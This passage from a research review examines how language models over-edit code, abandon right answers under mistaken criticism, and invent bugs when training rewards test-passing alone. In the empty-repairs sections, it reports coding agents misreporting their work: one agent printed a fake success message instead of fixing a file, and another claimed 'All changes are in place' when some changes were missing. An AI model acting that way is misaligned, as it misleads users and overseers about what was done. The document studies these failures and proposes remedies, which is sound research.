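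| Model | Set | Programs that passed | Edited lines that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Main | 76.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Main | 75.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Harder | 84.3% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harder | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Harder | 75.8% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost the same share of programs, but a much smaller share of GPT-5.1-Codex's edits was necessary. Over-editing lowers precision, but so do failed fixes, because an edit that doesn't fix its bug earns no credit. Failed fixes can't explain the gap in precision between these two models, though, since they failed about equally often.

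Without the instruction to keep edits minimal, precision dropped sharply in a sample of 500 programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell to below 20%.

### Rewarding small repairs in training

Models may over-edit partly because of how developers train them to write code. Reinforcement learning for programming often rewards any program that passes its tests, so a complete rewrite earns the same reward as a careful repair. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of edits by "edit cost", the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the faulty program. The one-line fix to the averaging function has an edit cost of 0.17, and the six-line rewrite has an edit cost of 1. When they trained models on correctness alone, repair rates improved, but edit cost eventually rose above 0.6.

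Their method, PRepair, first has the model plant faults in correct programs to produce training material. It then trains the model to repair them with a reward that depends on edit cost:

1. The model writes a group of repairs for the same faulty program, and a program tests each one.
2. Every wrong repair earns 0.
3. If too few of the repairs in the group are right, each right one earns 1, whatever its size.
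4. Once the share of right repairs reaches a threshold, each right one earns 1 − *β*·*σ*(*z*). Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which its edit cost exceeds the average for the right repairs in the group, *σ* is a function that converts *z* to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

With *β* at 0.05, a correct repair of average size earns a reward of 0.975, one that is a standard deviation larger earns 0.963, and one that is a standard deviation smaller earns 0.987. These differences are small, but they are the only differences in reward when every repair in a group is correct. A correct repair always earns more than a wrong one, so the model can't gain by making a small edit that fails. Computing the reward also doesn't require knowing the minimal fix.

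Ke and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on Python and on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They counted a repair as minimal if it was correct and changed no more code than the reference fix.

| Version of the model | Python: right | Python: right and minimal | Verilog: right | Verilog: right and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
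| Original, asked for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Trained on correctness alone | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Trained with the edit-aware reward | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The two trained versions repaired almost the same share of Verilog programs. But only about one in eight of the correct repairs was minimal after training on correctness alone, compared with 99% after training with the edit-aware reward. The Verilog result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the training and test programs came from the same collection and models planted the faults in both. The improvement was smaller but still large in the Python test, where people planted the faults.

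The threshold in step 3 seems to matter less than the penalty. When the researchers applied the penalty to every correct repair from the start, the Python model repaired 90.7% of programs and made minimal repairs in 81.7%, almost the same as before. Raising *β* to 0.25 lowered the figures to 88.8% and 77.9%.

In one of their examples, a function had to round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15, but the faulty version reversed the two directions. The model trained with the edit-aware reward swapped them back by changing two lines. The model trained on correctness alone replaced the function with a shorter one that lost the distinction between positive and negative numbers and still rounded −14.5 to −14.

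Zhu and colleagues used a harsher reward to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A working repair earns 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, and a failed one earns −0.2. The six-line rewrite of the averaging function would earn −0.25, less than a failed repair. Even so, on types of fault absent from the training material, the model repaired 78.2% of programs with an average excess of 0.050, compared with 73.5% and 0.189 when the reward was for correctness alone.

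Training the same model to imitate minimal fixes worked much less well. The model repaired 93.2% of programs with familiar types of faults but only 45.8% of those with new types.

Asking a model for small edits is easier than training it to make them, but it can make repairs less successful. When Ke and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make minimal changes to Verilog programs, its share of minimal repairs rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but its overall repair rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found a small average gain in newer models on short Python functions.

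### Does a pointer narrow the edit?

Few experiments vary an error pointer and also measure how much a reviser changes when it is free to rewrite the whole draft. Most count successful repairs instead. *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models* (2022), for example, gave an early OpenAI coding model three kinds of instruction: fix a bug somewhere in the program, fix a numbered line, or fix a particular statement. Naming the statement produced about as many repairs as giving no location. The same instructions could be used to study edit size, but counting repairs doesn't measure whether the model left the other lines alone.

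The closest thing to direct evidence is one case from Ho and colleagues. GPT-4o repaired a type error in a Java library twice, once with and once without seeing the earlier change that had introduced the bug. Both patches fixed the error in the right place, but the one written without seeing the earlier change also altered similar code elsewhere that was unrelated to the failure. The earlier change was partly a pointer because it showed which lines were new, but it also showed the previous code and what the change's author had intended. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a pattern and did not measure edit size across their 200 bugs.

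Sepidband and colleagues describe the reverse effect, in which more surrounding code led to a broader repair. In one case, a function failed to handle points with different numbers of coordinates. When GPT-5-mini saw only the faulty part of the code, it correctly filled in the missing coordinates with zeros. When it saw more of the library, it treated the problem as an inconsistency in the library's design and made the function reject such points. This is also a single case, and it involved limiting what the model saw, not naming a faulty line.

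Software can also force the edit to stay small. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) took 177 failed Python programs written by three models and used test results to find the most suspicious lines, usually only one per program. Software removed those lines, and the model that had written the draft filled the gap but could not change anything else. For comparison, Jha also tried removing a random passage of the same length and having the model write a new program from scratch. Each method had 16 attempts per program.

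| Method | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts that left the program unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap at the suspicious lines | 4.3% | 48.9% |
| Fill a gap at random lines | 1.1% | 41.4% |
| Write a new program | 10.1% | 10.2% |

Fresh attempts succeeded more than twice as often as edits at the suspicious lines. Widening the gap to about five lines left almost no programs unchanged, but fresh attempts still did better. Their advantage was even larger in a fourth model, from a different company, while one of the original three showed no clear difference. Edits at the suspicious lines did better overall than edits at random ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable within any single model.

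Jha's experiment can't show whether a pointer narrows an edit, because the program fixed the size of the edit in advance. The model received only the code on either side of the missing lines, with no indication that those lines were suspect, so it often wrote them again. The result is better evidence that a strict limit can prevent a repair, because the model can't complete it if the estimated location is wrong or code elsewhere also needs to change.

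The remaining, indirect evidence suggests that a pointer alone would reduce over-editing only modestly. A working repair must already fix the fault, so failure to find the fault can't fully explain the excess edits. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 working repairs that changed far more than the error required. It found that 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63.2% solved the task again by a different route, with many doing both. A model that adds checks to make the function robust could do so just as easily after being told which line was wrong.

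A pointer to line 4 might still help by implying that the other lines are sound, but a model could equally take one confirmed fault as a reason to distrust the rest. In translation, the models that Ki and Carpuat trained on marked errors also rewrote unmarked text. Feedback about symptoms doesn't seem to narrow edits either. When *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gave models the tests and error messages over several attempts, more programs passed, but precision generally stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, a complete coding agent, reached only about 50% precision with the same feedback.

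Whether a pointer causes needless changes at the marked place is even less certain. The correctness-preserving ratio that Choi and colleagues used for logic puzzles measures something close to this, but all of their feedback identified incorrect cells, so they had no comparison without marked cells. AdaPatcher, a 2025 repair system that Zhu and colleagues discuss, combines a bug locator with training that favours small edits, so its overall results don't show the effect of the location alone.

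The 400 functions with planted faults could be used to test whether a pointer narrows a revision and whether it causes edits to the line it marks, because the minimal fix for each function is known. A model could receive a verdict alone, a verdict with the faulty line marked, or a verdict with a sound line wrongly marked as faulty, each with and without the clause about keeping the original code. Fewer edits outside a correctly marked line would mean that the pointer had narrowed the revision, while more edits to a sound line when it was marked would mean that the pointer had caused them. The preservation clause is a demanding baseline for pointers, since it cut the average excess by a third without anyone having to locate the error.

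## Repairing errors that are not there

Marking a sound line as faulty is only one way to get a confabulated fix. Three situations can produce one, and the pens problem illustrates each:

- A false verdict says that a right draft is wrong. The model has correctly arrived at $108, the user objects, and the model decides that the discount doesn't apply to school orders and changes the bill to $144.
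- A false pointer names a sound passage. The user says that the first error is in step 1, and the model decides that the teacher needs pens too and changes 72 pens to 75.
- An empty repair follows accurate feedback about a real error, but the change only looks like a correction. The model replies that it has fixed the multiplication and writes "72 pens × $2.00 = $154.00".

False verdicts and false pointers might do different kinds of harm. A pointer implies an error at a specific place, so a model that trusts it may keep looking there until it invents one. A verdict leaves the whole answer open to change without suggesting a particular fault, so a model that finds nothing wrong may alter any step or start again. However, a false pointer is easier to refute because the model only has to check one step, such as multiplying 24 by 3 in step 1. To reject a verdict, it has to confirm every step.

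To test these hypotheses, researchers would have to take the same set of correct drafts, give some a false verdict and others a false pointer, and compare the damage with the damage from a neutral request to answer again. None of the experiments below does this.

### Challenging a right answer

Huang and colleagues found that just asking a model to look for problems can lead it to abandon right answers. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested open disagreement from the user. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Whether the answer was right or wrong, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply of limited length before choosing again. The table shows the results for three of the models.

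| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
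| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With longer replies, the models corrected more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they abandoned changed much less. Lee concludes that tests with short replies hide a model's ability to correct itself. But the models gave their first answer as a single letter, with no reasoning, so the reply was also their first chance to work through the question. Lee did not have them reason at the same length without a challenge, so the user's doubt may have contributed little to the gain.

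A model can also concede to a challenge in words but keep its answer. OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its longer replies on MMLU by conceding to the user, but abandoned only a fifth of its correct answers.

Other experiments found more harm than benefit. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) told models trained for chemistry that their answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The models abandoned 22% to 32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. They could see their earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, so they had little basis for keeping it. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise found that challenges without any argument made models give up correct short answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. Wrong answers are easier to correct on multiple-choice questions, where even a random switch can land on the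 right option.

*Not One Belief* also separated the effect of the user's disagreement from that of the alternative answer that often comes with it. On short factual questions, almost all of the persuasive effect came from the alternative answer. Suggesting a wrong correction may therefore do more harm than only flagging an error that isn't there.

Telling a model that it made an error may do more damage than the criticism that follows. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon 4 of 20 right answers, while criticism of its reasoning rarely had that effect. A further test on GPT-5.2 and an older GPT-4 model traced the changes to a statement telling the model that it had previously judged incorrectly. Without that statement, neither model abandoned a right answer in response to the same sort of criticism. The samples are very small, but the result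 is relevant to both verdicts and error pointers because both include the claim that an error exists.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) reports larger samples from five Gemini models. In one test, the models judged whether finished code met each of its requirements and then received a complaint that mentioned no failing case. They reversed their judgment on 744 of the 6,074 requirements that the code did meet (12.2%). Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the requirement was met, so the complaint made them less confident overall without helping them find real faults.

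In another test, mistaken criticism led the models to spoil 41 of 75 sound reports and calculations. Gemini 3.5 Flash spoiled all 15 of its drafts and Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest of the five, spoiled none. On code, however, Argon reversed 9.9% of its correct judgments, slightly more than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Pointing to a sound passage

A mistaken complaint often includes a rough location. In one of Bui's coding sessions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote a class that preserved cookies while a program logged in to a website, and all 153 tests passed. A simulated user then said the cookie handling in that class didn't seem right and asked the model to redo it. The model apologised, moved the cookie code elsewhere and broke three tests.

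Bui also tested complaints about a single requirement. A model submitted its code, a reviewer challenged one requirement, and a hidden test showed whether the complaint was justified. When the code had met the requirement, four Gemini models then broke it in 9% to 21% of cases. These unjustified complaints are false pointers to a requirement, and the results are the closest evidence from code on their effects. But Bui did not give the models an equally mistaken verdict that named no requirement on the same programs, so the figures can't show whether naming the requirement increased or reduced the damage.

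*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment in mathematics. Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, wrote 1,920 solutions to 30 AIME competition problems, and a panel of four other models looked for faulty steps. The panel flagged 877 solutions, of which 505 had the right answer. Nemotron then solved each of those problems again with its old solution in view. One version of the prompt included only the flagged step numbers, while the other added the panel's explanation of each fault and a severity rating.

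| Feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged steps only | 146 of 372 (39.2%) | 27 of 505 (5.3%) |
| Flagged steps with explanation and severity | 181 of 372 (48.7%) | 18 of 505 (3.6%) |

Feedback with explanations did less damage than step numbers alone, perhaps because a model can check an explanation. But the difference is only nine answers, and part of it may come from unfinished replies. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it contained no readable answer, which happened 49 times with step numbers alone and 27 times with explanations.

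Some of the pointers in these 505 cases may be correct, since a solution can reach the right answer despite a real flaw, such as a gap in a proof, and nobody checked the panel's findings by hand. The request also told Nemotron to solve the problem from scratch, and no condition gave it a verdict alone or no feedback. Some of the 27 damaged answers would probably have become wrong in any second attempt. Li's experiment with guessed locations had a similar weakness.

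Bui comes closest to varying how specific a false criticism is. On 476 difficult academic questions, half of the criticisms were mistaken and half were valid, and models received them either alone or with a concrete hint. Adding the hint raised the average of the rates at which models resisted mistaken criticisms and accepted valid ones from 26–55% to 57–72%, depending on the model. Bui reports only this average for criticism without a hint, so the hint might have helped models fix wrong answers while also making them abandon more right ones. The hints also concerned content rather than the location of an error.

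The model can also produce the false pointer itself, as GPT-4 often did when Stechly and colleagues had it criticise its own graph colourings.

### Empty repairs

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) identified mistaken claims in the reasoning of coding agents, replaced one with a correct claim, and had the agent continue from there. This usually worked. In runs with several mistaken claims, 91 of 102 single corrections removed the defect linked to the claim, but only 9 completed the task, because other defects remained. Across all kinds of runs, the agent failed to make the intended repair in 20. In about half of those, it left the defective code untouched, and in three of them DeepSeek-V3.2 resubmitted its original patch unchanged.

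A patch can also be new without repairing anything. *ChainSWE* (2026), which has agents fix a series of bugs in the same project, describes a case where DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to change a particular file. The agent left the file alone and wrote a separate script that reproduced the problem, worked around it and printed a success message. It later wrote a correct patch for the next bug, but tests failed because the earlier repair was missing.

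Agents also report such work as finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false statements in agents' reports, and 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. This is a share of the false statements, so it doesn't show how often agents make them. One agent was supposed to replace a text box with a drop-down list. It updated one form, checked that the program still built, and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still used text boxes. The build could not have exposed this false statement, because the program worked with either type of control.

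### How training on tests led models to invent bugs

Training may be one cause of needless repairs. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on 5,274 Python programs, rewarding each revision that passed its tests. Every program contained a bug, so returning it unchanged never earned a reward.

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was periodically tested on 200 bug-free programs to see how training affected its handling of correct code. Each program came with the prompt used in training, which called the program buggy and told the model to fix the bugs, so the model received a false verdict. The share of these programs it left unchanged fell from 30.8% before training to 20.5% by the end, although it had become much better at repairing faulty ones.

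PreciseCoder, their alternative method, keeps the reward for passing the tests and adds one for editing the right lines. It needs a reference solution for each training program and works as follows:

1. A program matches each block of the model's changes to the corresponding part of the reference fix.
2. To check one block, it takes the reference solution, replaces that part with the model's version and runs the tests. If they pass, the model has repaired that fault.
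3. It finds the smallest part of the block that still repairs the fault. Those lines count as necessary, up to a little more than the length of the reference fix.
4. Precision is again the share of edited lines that were necessary, and recall is the share of faults repaired. Recall counts as 1 if the whole program passes its tests.

The two are combined in an *F*₁ score, and the reward is

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

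reward = ⅔*T* + ⅓*F*₁

where *T* is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. For the averaging function in the earlier sections, the one-line fix earns the full reward of 1. The six-line rewrite has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so its *F*₁ is 0.29 and its reward is 0.76. A failed revision that repairs one of two faults also earns something, which it would not if only the tests counted. In training, the method rescales *T* and *F*₁ separately within each group of six attempts before combining them, and the weights ensure that a working repair always ranks above a failed one.

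Checking the location has an advantage over rewarding small edits. In the untrained models, edit size barely correlated with passing the tests (about 0.13), while *F*₁ correlated much more strongly (above 0.62). A model can therefore improve its *F*₁ without giving up working repairs.

Zhan and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,205 new faulty programs and 1,512 correct ones, which they again presented as buggy.

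| Model | Training | Faulty programs repaired | Lines edited per faulty program | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None added | 36.5% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None added | 41.2% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
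| Qwen3.5-9B | Tests only | 63.9% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 72.9% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Tests only | 76.3% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

Training with a reward based only on tests made all three models more likely to change correct code. Zhan and colleagues overstate the effect of this reward when they call it the root cause of invented bugs, because the models already changed more than 60% of the correct programs before the training. Although the trained models changed more correct programs, they broke fewer of them, as far as tests could detect, presumably because they had become better programmers.

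PreciseCoder made models change correct programs less often, even though its training included no correct programs, but the changes they still made were no safer. The 9-billion-parameter model broke about 24% of the correct programs it changed, compared with 16% after training on tests alone. Much of the reduction in changes may come from penalising excess edits of any kind. With the edit-size penalty designed by Ke and colleagues, the three models left 43% to 47% of correct programs unchanged, not far below the share with PreciseCoder. The location check more clearly reduced damage, which was lower than with the size penalty in all three models.

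On 99% of correct programs, the 9-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model proposed and rejected possible bugs until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. It left 52% of those programs unchanged, compared with 14% of the few on which it stopped sooner. The model may therefore have left some programs unchanged because it ran out of tokens while looking for bugs, rather than because it decided there were none.

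The benefits extended to real projects in SWE-bench Verified, where the 9-billion-parameter model resolved 32.7% of issues after PreciseCoder training, compared with 28.1% after training on tests alone. Its reasoning also helped other models. When GPT-5.6 Sol received this reasoning along with the faulty program, the share of its edits that were necessary rose by 4.6 points and its repair rate rose by 1.2 points. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helps because it identifies the faulty line and evaluates each edit, which would make it an error pointer with a diagnosis.

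### Allowing the model to change nothing

A simpler remedy is to use a prompt that does not assume there is a bug. Zhan and colleagues reworded the request to ask the model to check for a bug first and return the program unchanged if it found none. The original 9-billion-parameter model then left 71.0% of correct programs unchanged, up from 36.6%, a larger gain than PreciseCoder training had produced. Combining the new prompt with the training raised the share to 73.7%.

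Adding correct programs to the training data had a similar effect without the new wording. The same model left 71.8% of correct programs unchanged. However, it repaired 61.3% of faulty programs, compared with 63.9% after training on tests with faulty programs alone.

Zhan and colleagues tested the new wording only on correct code, where changing nothing is always right. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested a similar instruction on both correct and faulty code. They took 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified and applied the developers' fix before the agent started, so the bug report was out of date. Given only the report, agents built on five recent models made needless changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

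| Request | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged | GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking the model to verify the bug was not enough unless the request also allowed it to change nothing. With either of the last two requests, Sonnet recognised in about 80% of cases that the bug was already fixed, but it was much more likely to leave the code alone when the request allowed it. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference. Liu and Meng's instruction to verify first did stop GPT-4o-mini from changing right answers to wrong ones. However, a question-answering model can complete its task by confirming its answer, while an agent asked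 for a fix may treat an empty patch as failure.

Permission to leave the code unchanged also made agents too passive when a bug was only partly fixed. For each of 150 issues, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty patch written by a weaker model. With the report alone, Sonnet changed the code in 29.3% of cases and resolved 8.7% of the issues. With the added permission, it changed the code in 18.7% and resolved 6.0%. GPT-5.4 mini's resolution rate fell from 5.3% to 2.9%. The differences in resolution could be due to chance, but both models clearly had trouble telling a partial repair from a complete one.

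Making a model less likely to change its answers also makes it less likely to fix wrong ones. When Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B so that it never abandoned a right answer, its correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Bui found that increasingly firm instructions to resist criticism also led Gemini models to reject valid hints more often.

In Bui's remedy, the model records what it has checked and only then reads the feedback. The record lists the main claims behind the work, the evidence for each and the model's confidence. The model investigates specific complaints, but when a complaint is vague, it keeps the claims it was confident about and asks which case failed. With this method, the Gemini models spoiled 9 of the 75 sound reports instead of 41, and fixed 23 of the 25 faulty ones instead of 24. When they wrote the record after reading the complaint, they spoiled 34 sound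 reports, which suggests that the complaint influenced the record.

The method worked less well on unfinished programs. In one set of coding sessions, a simulated user mixed mistaken complaints with real bug reports. The table pools results for four Gemini models, with 80 sessions for each method.

| Method | Sound requirements broken | Real bugs fixed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | 12.8% | 55.6% | 43.8% |
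| Rerun the relevant tests before responding | 8.8% | 38.1% | 27.5% |
| Write a record before every message | 12.1% | 39.1% | 27.5% |
| Write a record only when unsure | 11.1% | 46.2% | 36.2% |

Bui emphasises that Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 17 of 23 real bugs, instead of 12, when it wrote a record only if unsure. But across the four models, every method in the table fixed fewer real bugs than no method, and none clearly reduced the number of sound requirements the models broke. Bui suggests that an early record can commit the model to work it has not yet tested.

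A record can also preserve a mistaken judgment. In one session, a model had met all six of its goals and rightly left its program unchanged after a vague complaint from the user. But in its next record, the model wrote that the program needed revision, citing the complaint as evidence. When the user complained again, the model rewrote the program, which then met only one of the six goals.
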